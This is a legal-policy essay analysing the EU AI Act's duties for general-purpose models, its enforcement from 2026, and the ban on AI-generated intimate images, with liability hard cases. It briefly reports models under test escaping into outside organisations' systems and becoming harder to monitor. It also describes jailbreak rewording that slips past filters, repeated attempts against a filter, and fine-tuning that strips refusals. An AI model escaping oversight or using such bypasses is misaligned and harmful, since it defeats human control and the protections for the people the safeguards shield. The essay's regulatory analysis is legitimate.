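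The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a 36-hour session. Parliament got binding duties for models, while the three governments got light duties for most developers and codes of practice as a way to comply. Article 25 kept the Council's idea of sharing responsibility along the value chain. The Spanish draft had presumed that a model was in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and the final text lowered this threshold to 10^25.

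### What model developers owe

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on who has to comply. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The guidelines also count models that turn text into images or video. A model above the threshold does not qualify if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

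| Duty | Most general-purpose models | The same, under an open-source licence | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

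The model's developer must give downstream developers documentation that explains the model's abilities and limits well enough for them to meet their own legal duties. It covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the length and format of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The software firm that makes the debt collector's voice agent is entitled to all this. But the firm does not have to tell the model's developer what it is building, and the developer has no duty to ask if its model is not a systemic-risk model.

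Kutterer doubts that such documentation should be required only for general-purpose models. A firm that buys a narrow model also needs to know whether the training data is biased, but has to get that information by contract. The difference probably has more to do with the politics of 2023 than with what firms need.

### Systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a large effect on the Union's market, and can spread through the products built on those models. The effect on the market can come from the number of people the models reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

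The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because of its benchmark results or the number of its users.

Kutterer calls these definitions tautological because the category consists of models whose abilities match the most advanced ones, and the risks are those specific to such abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a long list of risks, most of which smaller models had already shown. The new one arose when the model was combined with other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards blocked. If "specific" means "new", the law would ignore familiar risks that become much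 worse as models improve. Kutterer also expects the computing threshold to become less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing.

Article 55 lists the extra duties, and the main one is to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. This duty is outcome-based in its subject matter because it concerns possible harms and names no application. A developer must consider the risk that a user might cause an epidemic, whether through a chatbot, a laboratory tool or a program that does not exist yet.

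Article 55 is still not an outcome-based prohibition, because causing harm is not itself a breach. A developer that tests its model thoroughly, adopts the best available safeguards and reports honestly to the Commission has not broken Article 55, even if someone then uses the model to kill sixty people. Skipping the tests is a breach even if the model never hurts anyone. The article also doesn't specify how far a developer must reduce a risk before releasing a model. SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act did set a standard, though a vague one, by prohibiting release if the risk was unreasonable.

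Coglianese and Crum would call the duty a leash, like the laws now in force in California. It is stricter than most rules of that kind, because a developer has to reduce the risk as well as describe it.

Article 93 goes further and comes close to a release ban. If the Commission's own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A developer that ignores the order faces a fine. Like an American export notice, the order concerns one company's product and follows an official finding, but the Act gives the criteria in advance.

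### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code that summer. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

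The safety chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes an attack or accident easier, or its effects worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical systems.
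- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

These risks overlap with the critical harms in California's SB 1047, which had no equivalent of manipulation. The threshold for manipulation is high enough that a chatbot pushing one lonely user towards self-harm would not meet it, although the ban on manipulation in Article 5 might apply. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights.

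For each risk, the developer describes how the harm could occur, tests the model, estimates the harm's probability and severity, and compares the result with risk levels it set beforehand. It promises to release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable, and it sends a report explaining its reasons to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises models. This is the missing rule on release, but each company decides for itself what risk is acceptable. New York's amended law has the same weakness, though in Europe the AI Office can at least see the reasoning and reject it.

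The Code is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a company has complied. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. To show that it meets its duties, a developer can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer that refuses to sign must show this in another way.

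### When changing a model makes someone its provider

A company that fine-tunes a model might become the provider of a new model, with all the duties above. If any change had this effect, thousands of small firms would have to give the Commission documents about models they barely understand. The July 2025 guidelines therefore treat a downstream developer as the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

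Suppose training the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations. The software firm would become a model provider only if it used more than 2 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune the model on its recorded phone calls. Williams and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much computation as the original training. Here that would be under 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a thirtieth of the threshold. If the firm does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other.

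A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to be treated as a provider has to document only its own changes. If the model is one with systemic risk, the company takes on the full set of duties, including the risk assessment.

Hardly anyone will cross the threshold, which is good for small firms. But the threshold is based on effort, and removing a model's safeguards takes very little. Under the guidelines, someone who does this for a few hundred euros and republishes the model is not its provider. The original developer has to deal with the danger in advance, because the Act's recitals list the removal of safeguards among the things that affect systemic risk. For an open-weight model, that may mean assessing before release what the model could do without any safeguards.

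The guidelines also cover developers that clearly bar others from distributing or using their models in the Union. If a firm builds such a model into a product and sells the product there anyway, the firm becomes the provider of the model as well.

### Giving a general system a high-risk purpose

Article 25 covers changes of purpose, which need no computing. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of a high-risk system. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems.

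Suppose a start-up in Vienna connects a chatbot to its clients' job applications and sells the result as a tool that ranks candidates. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the start-up must manage the system's risks, document it, provide for human oversight and check that it complies with the Act before selling it. The start-up replaces the chatbot's supplier as the provider of that system. If the supplier had advertised the chatbot for ranking applicants, it would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the beginning, because advertising helps determine a system's intended purpose.

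The rule works well for the start-up but less well for a hotel manager who pastes eighty job applications into the same chatbot and asks for the best five. On a literal reading, she has also changed the system's purpose, so she would have a manufacturer's duties for software she cannot inspect.

The original supplier must help the new provider, and Regulation 2026/1744 specifies how. Where relevant, the supplier must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow targeted technical access, including for testing. The 2024 text mentioned "necessary information", technical access and other assistance only in general terms.

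The 2026 wording makes plain that a supplier owes neither cooperation nor documentation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Unlike the Council's 2022 draft, it does not require good faith, so a supplier could apparently publish the exclusion while knowing that hundreds of customers ignore it. A policy that allows hiring decisions "only with human review" is probably not enough, because it permits the high-risk use conditionally. The drafting is also careless. The last sentence disapplies the whole paragraph of the Act, including the rule that the original supplier stops being the provider. The legislature can hardly have meant a company that forbids high-risk uses to stay responsible for them.

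The opt-out does not affect any documentation that a model developer owes to downstream developers under the separate rules for models. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and access the provider needs. The 2026 regulation added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, which had named systems, tools and components but not models. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

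None of this applies yet. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The legislature's stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were late.

Even then, Article 25 would not cover the debt collector's voice agent, because calling people about debts is not on the high-risk list. The rules on models also do little for the woman who lost her job. They entitle the software firm to documentation but do not require anyone to check that the agent is calling the right person.

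### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce model developers' duties since 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order corrections and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. Downstream developers can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain about a model developer that breaches its duties, for instance by withholding documentation.

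Regulation 2026/1744 also gave the AI Office supervision of systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, with exceptions for areas including law enforcement and banking. The office can inspect company premises and impose daily penalties. National authorities still supervise products that other firms build. A national authority would therefore oversee the voice agent, while the AI Office would oversee the model behind it.

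The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers.

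The first serious cases concern the summer's break-ins, in which models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where the Union was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

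The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and Constantin reports lawyers' argument that the exemption for research before release puts testing outside the Act. The Commission could reply that Article 55 refers to systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. It could also reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase seems to describe planned trials rather than an escape. The Commission's position is strongest if the model was already on sale. Otherwise the developers might have no obligations under the Act for the kind of accident that the Code calls loss of control.

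Limited capacity is another weakness. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain to European leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups ask the Union to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results. Their complaint seems fair, because a developer that underreports its computing may never enter the upper tier unless the Commission has some other reason to investigate.

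### The objection that nobody can judge a model apart from its use

The French, German and Italian position still has supporters after the deal. They can point out that the same knowledge of chemistry helps a pharmacist and a poisoner, who differ in what they do with it. Wang and colleagues observe that test scores predict performance on real tasks only loosely. A developer asked to assess its model without a specific use in mind may produce a long document about hypothetical users.

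Kutterer replies that systemic risks are by nature not restricted to one use, so rules about them extend the Act's risk-based approach without abandoning it. She also argues that the rules burden few companies and benefit everyone who builds on those companies' models. If a thousand firms use one model, it makes sense for the developer to test it once for a dangerous ability, because most of the firms could not run the test and none could remove the ability from the original model.

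The reply works well for some harms and badly for others. Whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen depends on the model, and an expert can investigate it without knowing who the customers are. Discrimination in hiring also depends on the instructions the model gets, the applications it reads and what the employer does with the ranking. The final Act more or less follows this division. It requires an assessment of the model for the harms in the Code, and it puts the main duties for hiring on whoever gives the system that purpose. For everything else, developers mostly have to provide documentation, which does not require them to judge uses.

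Developers' tests are likely to be least informative in borderline cases such as manipulation. Manipulation is on the Code's list, but it depends on the audience and the message much more than making a pathogen does.

### The objection that rules on uses come too late

A rule on uses can apply only once somebody has the model. For an open-weight model, as with export notices, that is too late to stop copies from spreading. The Act's history supports this objection. The Commission proposed the high-risk rules in 2021, and they will first apply at the end of 2027. Negotiators agreed on the duties for models in December 2023, and those began to apply less than two years later.

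That comparison somewhat understates how quickly rules on uses can be made and applied. The high-risk rules are late because they depend on detailed technical standards, not because they concern uses. The original bans in Article 5, which need no such standards, were the first part of the Act to take effect, and the ban on AI-generated intimate images took effect within five months of the regulation that created it. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only in areas the list already covers and only if the risk is comparable.

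Rules on models can also come too late. Developers often learn what a model can do from its users, and someone may get around its safeguards months after release. A law that relies on assessment before release will miss abilities that nobody thought to test. The computing threshold also becomes outdated, as Kutterer expected, whereas a ban on a use covers new models of any size without amendment.

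Late enforcement matters more when nobody can repair the harm. If a hiring tool turns out to be biased, an authority can stop its use, the employer can reconsider the applications, and a court can award compensation. No comparable remedy exists after an epidemic, and nobody can recall model parameters once they are published. In those cases, an imperfect assessment before release is better than a precise rule that applies afterwards. The case for regulating the model is weaker where an authority could still put things right.

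## The 2026 European ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent

In late December 2025 the social network X gave its users a new way to edit pictures with Grok, an AI chatbot. Many people used it to make sexualised images of women and girls, which they posted on the site. Euronews (2026) put the number of images in the millions. According to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026), European authorities opened investigations almost immediately under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the EU's data protection rules.

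Existing law left gaps. The Digital Services Act makes platforms remove illegal images once they know of them, but it does not cover a standalone app that sends a fake nude only to the customer who ordered it. From 2027 a directive on violence against women will make it a crime across the Union to produce and then publish such images, but it will not cover someone who makes them and never publishes them. Under the AI Act's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models could decide whether to treat the images as a risk.

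Parliament and the Council responded by adding two bans to the Commission's bill to simplify the AI Act. Parliament backed its version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, as heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps* reported. On 7 May the two institutions agreed on a joint text, which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 in July. The regulation added both bans to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, and companies have had to comply with them since 2 December.

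### The material the bans cover

The ban on intimate material, in point (ba), covers realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. It does not apply if the person explicitly consented to the making of that particular material, so consent to a swimwear shoot does not cover using software to make nude images from the photographs.

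Recital 12 of the regulation lists the intimate parts covered, including exposed buttocks and female breasts. Realism depends on how the material shows the person, not on the setting, so the ban covers a believable nude of a politician on the moon but not a cartoon of her. The ban also excludes nudes of people who do not exist and medical imaging done with the patient's consent. Under paragraph 1b, brightening an existing nude photograph does not count as manipulation unless the change exposes more of the body or alters the sexual activity.

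Seck and Maier point out that this definition would not necessarily cover many of the Grok images that started the affair, because they showed women in bikinis. For the same reason, the ban would probably not cover pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie, a recent example that Soares (2026) mentions in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*. The ban also does not cover fake images of Muslim women without a hijab, which one researcher told Soares some of these women would experience as a serious violation of privacy.

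Point (bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 directive defines it. Consent is irrelevant, and according to the recitals the ban covers wholly synthetic material. The only exception is where national law provides what the directive calls a "without right" defence. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that this lets member states protect work with a medical or scientific purpose, for example. The recitals also give the examples of police investigations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Without such a defence, a developer might commit the offence by testing its own safeguards. But because the defence depends on national law, the same test could be lawful in one member state and legally doubtful in another.

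### Paragraph 1a, clause by clause

On their own, points (ba) and (bb) would forbid nearly every image generator, since a determined user can make almost any of them produce a nude image. Paragraph 1a narrows both bans by setting separate conditions for suppliers and deployers.

A supplier breaks the law if its system is intended to generate the forbidden material. If a company advertises an app for undressing colleagues in photos, the advertisement establishes that purpose, and an authority does not need to examine the app's filters.

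A supplier with no such purpose breaks the law only if three conditions are met:

1. The forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions.
2. Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that somebody has observed or reported.

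The first condition depends on facts about the system, not the customer. It therefore does not help a supplier to say it did not know about a user who made a nude image of his neighbour from a photograph. The test is whether the system would do the same for the next person who asked.

"Reproducible" excludes a freak image that nobody could get twice, but the regulation does not say how often an outcome must recur. Suppose a request produces a forbidden image once in every 50 attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of getting at least one such image in *n* attempts is:

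1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a filter stops 98% of requests and attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting past it at least once. The filter therefore offers little protection if another attempt takes a few seconds, and an authority could reasonably call the outcome reproducible.

The rule for deployers is much narrower. A deployer breaks it only by using a system "for the purpose of" generating the forbidden material, including by bypassing the safeguards of a lawful system. An advertising agency that uses an unfiltered image generator to make pictures of sofas does not break this rule.

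The ban also leaves out most of the people who make these images. A schoolboy who uses an app at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is not a deployer, because his use is private. The ban applies to users only if they are businesses, public bodies or people who make such images professionally, so Soares's description of it as applying to users who intentionally create the images is too broad. The schoolboy is subject to criminal law, which still varies between countries, while the Act deals with the company that supplied his app.

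### What counts as adequate

Recital 12 lists measures a supplier could take, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report images. A supplier does not need all of them. Its measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material in each specific case.

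Under that test, a company that copies its rivals' filters still fails if the filters do not work, even though it has met the industry standard. California's SB 1047, by contrast, would have counted a favourable comparison with other developers in a company's defence. The word "demonstrably" also means that a supplier needs test results to show an authority, not just a general assurance that it takes safety seriously.

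The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the more lenient recital accepts measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override it, so a supplier that relies on the recital takes a small legal risk. The recital's standard is still more sensible, because no known filter blocks all such material.

Suppliers must plan for foreseeable attempts to get round their safeguards, unless the attempts require significant technical modification. For example, if people on a public forum explain that a filter blocks "naked" but accepts "in a dress made of clear glass", further requests of that kind are foreseeable.

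A supplier must also correct observed or reported misuse. Recital 12 suggests ways for companies that control their systems through a website or platform to monitor and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. A lawful image generator may become prohibited if its supplier ignores reports of misuse.

The duty also improves on the Commission's guidelines to the older bans, which gave suppliers some reason not to check their own platforms. Abuse detection is one of the safeguards listed for this duty, so a supplier that chooses not to check for abuse weakens its defence.

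Corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the supplier released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases as an example. For a published model, that presumably means releasing a corrected version, withdrawing the old one and asking hosting sites to do the same.

### Five cases

*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes apps built to digitally undress people. The first few pictures are free, a new customer needs only an email address, and an ordinary portrait is enough to make a fake. The supplier of such an app breaks the law because of the app's purpose. Asking customers to tick a box confirming that they have permission would not help much. Recital 12 requires systems made for intimate images to have a means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person shown, and a customer's tick does not show that she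 consented. If the app runs on another company's general-purpose model, it is unclear whether that company is responsible, as it is under the older bans.

Suppose a general image generator, sold as a design tool for small businesses, blocks a short list of rude words but undresses people when asked in slightly different terms. The supplier breaks the law even though it never wanted this, and even if explicit images are a tiny share of the tool's output, because the result is foreseeable and reproducible and its safeguards are far weaker than its competitors'. The same company would almost certainly not be liable under the Texan "sole intent" test. An authority can act without finding a victim, since it can test the tool itself.

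A supplier is not in breach because one user gets round its filters, provided its measures matched the state of the art and had worked well in tests. For example, a supplier might train its model to refuse, check every output and pay outside testers to attack the system, and a user might still get a fake nude of his manager after a weekend of writing a complicated series of prompts. But once the user posts his method online, the supplier has to respond. The regulation sets no deadline, but a supplier that closes the gap in three days is probably compliant, while one that leaves it open for three months is probably not.

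If a company publishes an open-weight image model and a stranger trains it further on pornography until its refusals disappear, the original developer's responsibility depends on the meaning of "significant technical modification". If "significant" refers to effort, easy fine-tuning may not qualify, and the developer may have to guard against it. If it refers to the effect on the system, removing the refusals is clearly significant. A developer whose only safeguard is a separate filter that anyone can switch off by changing one line of code is in a weak position under either reading. Removing nudity from the training data is a better safeguard for a published model, because the stranger then has to supply the missing material and train the model on it.

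The ban is also hard to apply to the stranger. If he sells an app based on the altered model, he is the supplier of a new system and breaks the law. If he only uploads the parameters to a file-sharing site as a hobby, he may not have placed an AI system on the market, because the Act defines that as a commercial activity and because the parameters are a model, not a system. The ban is probably weakest here, since one altered model can serve any number of private users.

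An events company asks an image generator for a picture of a singer on a beach, and the result shows her topless. The company has not broken the ban, because it did not use the system to make an intimate image and the recital excludes accidental generation. If it published the picture anyway, she could sue under national law. The supplier has not broken the ban either if nobody can reproduce the result. But if ordinary requests for beach pictures regularly produce nudes of real people, the outcome is reproducible and the supplier must fix it, even though its customers have done nothing wrong.

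### Support and objections

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, supported a ban during the negotiations. Its policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), argued that only suppliers without adequate safeguards should be liable, because nobody can rule out a jailbreak with certainty. It also argued that anyone who strips the safeguards from a model should be responsible for the resulting system, rather than the model's original developer. The final text largely follows this advice, though it does not settle how much a developer must do to make safeguards difficult to remove. The regulation did not adopt AlgorithmWatch's broader proposal that apps and general-purpose systems obtain consent for any edited image of a real person, with exceptions for art and satire.

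Two months later AlgorithmWatch also signed *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups that urged Parliament to reject the whole bill. The two positions are compatible because the joint paper mostly criticizes other parts of the bill, such as the delay to the high-risk rules. It accepts that the harm is severe but objects that the legislature rushed the bans through in a bill on simplification. Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for a yearly review of the list of prohibited practices, which would have allowed more consultation. The objection is fair, but a slower process would have left the apps legal for longer.

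The groups' main objection to the content of the ban is that suppliers will block too much. A company can be fined €35 million for letting through a forbidden image but faces no fine for refusing a lawful one, so it has good reason to refuse anything doubtful, including consensual adult work, sexual health information and art. The recitals list what remains lawful, but they give nobody a right to make it with a particular company's system. Seck and Maier add that checking consent might require sex workers, for whom being identified can be dangerous, to hand over proof of identity to show that they agreed to their own pictures.

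EDRi and its partners also warned against making a supplier liable merely because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system. Paragraph 1a largely addresses this concern, because a system's ability to produce the material does not make its supplier liable unless safeguards are missing. The groups were still cautious about the final wording, with some reason, since suppliers must prevent foreseeable jailbreaks and nobody has yet settled which jailbreaks count as foreseeable.

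### How vague is "reasonable and adequate"?

In March, Seck and Maier complained that neither institution's proposal explained which safeguards would be enough. They wanted suppliers to publish detailed explanations of how their measures work so that independent technologists could check them. The final recital helps by listing measures and giving a standard for judging them, but it does not require publication or set a figure for how far a supplier must reduce the likelihood of a forbidden image.

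A fixed number in the law would have become outdated, and a company could have tuned its system to pass a single official test. The vagueness will also cost large companies less than critics might fear. Markéta Gregorová, a member of Parliament who worked on the bill, told Soares that most providers already have such measures and would face minimal costs. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for a small firm that sells photo-editing software and does not know whether the filter it bought is good enough.

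Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on the day the bans took effect, and that the consultation runs until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply for at least five weeks before they can read the final guidelines. Like the guidelines on the older prohibitions, the new ones will not bind the courts.

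### Gaps in enforcement

According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), the primary enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are lawful. Soares found in June that only eight member states had designated one, and that even those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed the necessary laws. Italy and Denmark were among the few that had done so. Sadia Berdaï, who leads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, said that without a national law "we are not competent to enforce the AI Act". Her office could act under data protection law in the meantime.

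The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, as well as those embedded in very large online platforms. Grok belongs to both groups, so the AI Office would handle a repeat of the episode on X, starting from the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. That arrangement makes sense for a company of that size, but it leaves the typical undressing app, which often runs on another developer's model, to national authorities.

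Although those apps are the easiest to condemn, they are probably the hardest to punish. Jarovsky notes that small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the Act's two limits on fines. A firm with a yearly turnover of €1 million therefore faces a fine of at most €70,000 (7%), which its owners might treat as a business expense. An order to take the app off the market would harm the business more, but the owners may be anonymous or outside the Union, and they can reopen under another name. EDRi's paper adds that a European company may still develop such a system and sell it abroad.

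In Britain, the police enforce new criminal offences that cover these tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives officers guidance on them. A criminal offence can reach individuals whom a fine on a company would barely affect, although officers will have as much trouble as regulators in finding a supplier overseas.

### Could the safeguards test work for other harms?

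The rule for suppliers is a safeguards test whose general form is not specific to nudity. Under European product liability law, courts already apply a somewhat similar test when they decide whether a product was defective, but they do so after an injury, while the ban applies its test beforehand.

The test works well for intimate images because the forbidden result is an output. A tester can type a request, look at the picture and record whether the system failed, and can then repeat this 10,000 times. The harm is also largely complete once the picture exists, so nobody has to predict what a user will do next. Other harms differ on both points:

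| Harmful result | Can a tester recognise it from the output alone? | Lawful outputs that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Usually | Very few, such as police work |
| Fake nude of a real person | The nudity, but not the lack of consent | Images made with consent |
| Instructions for a toxic gas | Usually, if the tester is a chemist | Some teaching and safety material |
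| Fraudulent email | Rarely | Genuine emails from banks |
| Biased rejection of a job applicant | No, only by comparing many decisions | Fair rejections |

Even for intimate images, an AI system cannot determine whether the person consented. Suppliers of general-purpose models can have them refuse to make any realistic nude of a real person, which blocks some lawful pictures but very little that most customers want. Applying the same approach to fraudulent emails would be unreasonable, because the model would have to refuse to write about bank accounts, deliveries or passwords, and the lawful uses lost would be worth far more than the frauds prevented.

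Instructions for weapons are the best candidate for an extension. Experts can write down what a model must not explain, and developers already train models to refuse it, so a regulator could compare a model with the state of the art. But someone who has the instructions still has to find the ingredients and make the weapon, so the regulator would have to decide how much help counts as the harmful result. It is also harder to tell a chemistry lesson from a weapon recipe than to tell whether a person in an image is clothed or naked.

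For biased hiring, the test would have to apply to a pattern across many outputs instead of a single output. A regulator could send the same 1,000 applications through a system twice, changing only the names, and compare the rejection rates. That would show whether the bias is reproducible, but not who should have prevented it, because bias in hiring depends on the employer as well as the model. A safeguards test for hiring would fit the firm that sells the hiring tool better than the company that trained the model.

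## Three hard cases under each rule

The ban on AI-generated intimate images adds a sixth rule for deciding whether a supplier is responsible for a use it knew nothing about. The other five are a ban on listed uses, a ban on creating an unreasonable risk, liability for a defective product, liability for assisting someone else's wrong, and the knowledge test in export law. These rules give different answers in hard cases such as a fraud committed with a retrained model, a break-in that nobody intended, and an assault planned with several chatbots.

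Some of the tests do not directly apply to these facts. The release bans in California's SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act never took effect, export controls do not cover fraud or assault, and the safeguards test applies only to intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Answers under those tests are therefore inferences from the wording or by analogy, even where the wording is clear.

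### A fraud with a retrained open-weight model

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight language model that refuses to help with bank scams. A stranger downloads it and, for a few hundred dollars, trains it further on stolen bank letters until it stops refusing. He then uses it to write to two million people, posing as their banks. Four hundred of them lose an average of $5,000, or $2 million in all.

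Retraining is only one of the changes he could make. Williams and colleagues also describe connecting a model to outside tools and adding software that lets it work through a task by itself. A program that sends the letters and answers the replies might help him more than retraining, without changing the model's parameters. Keeping the model on the company's own servers would make his work harder but not impossible. In one experiment, researchers got past OpenAI's checks and used the fine-tuning access it sells to customers to train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions.

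The stranger is guilty of fraud whatever tool he used. Neither the European nor the Texan list of banned uses includes fraud, but the European ban on manipulation probably covers him, because he uses deceptive techniques that lead people into very costly decisions, and someone who runs a fraud as a business is hardly a private user. An authority would have to prove the deception, its effect on the victims' decisions and significant harm. The company that published the model is much less exposed, because Article 5 does not clearly cover the supplier of a bare model, and the Texan statute does not make the company liable for what another person does with its system.

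A ban on unreasonable risk would not apply at this scale, since SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act counted financial damage only in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Even if the losses reached $1 billion, the original RAISE Act would have applied only if the model acted with no meaningful human intervention, and this man chose the victims and the story. If the retrained model had run the whole fraud by itself, the company might have been liable for publishing the model. Not knowing about him would not have been a defense, because liability would have depended on whether that kind of misuse was foreseeable.

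The victims cannot use product liability because they lost only money. The European directive does not cover financial loss on its own, and American product law usually does not either. An American victim could still claim that publishing the model was negligent. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan rejects strict liability for misuse, which would make a developer pay if its model taught a beginner to program so well that he could hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly any court would accept that. But Ramakrishnan also calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

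Under negligence law, the company would gain little by arguing that no known safeguard survives retraining. Ramakrishnan cites a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there. The woman lost because the risk was small. The fraud victims would probably lose for a similar reason, because scammers can get convincing bank letters from many other sources, so this model added little to the danger.

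They would also have to prove that this model wrote the letters, which is hard when the developer of a downloaded model has no logs. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation therefore gives companies a reason to release models for download, the riskier option, although under negligence law that choice can also count against them.

The company's ignorance is a complete defence under the tests of assistance and knowledge, because it has no customer to check and an accomplice must know of the particular fraud and consciously help with it. A site that hosts models might know more. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be altered versions of others. If the stranger uploads his version to such a site under a name that advertises it to scammers, and the site leaves it up after a complaint, the site has specific knowledge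 that the company lacks. That alone would probably not make the site an accomplice.

If a legislature extended the safeguards test to fraud, the stranger would be in breach because he used the model for the forbidden purpose. The company's position would seem to depend on whether cheap retraining is a "significant technical modification", as with image models. But the unaltered model would probably also write a polite letter from a bank for anyone who did not mention fraud. The result would then be foreseeable without any modification, and the company's liability would depend on whether it could have adopted a reasonable safeguard. It probably could not have built one into the model itself, because a false letter from a bank looks like a real one.

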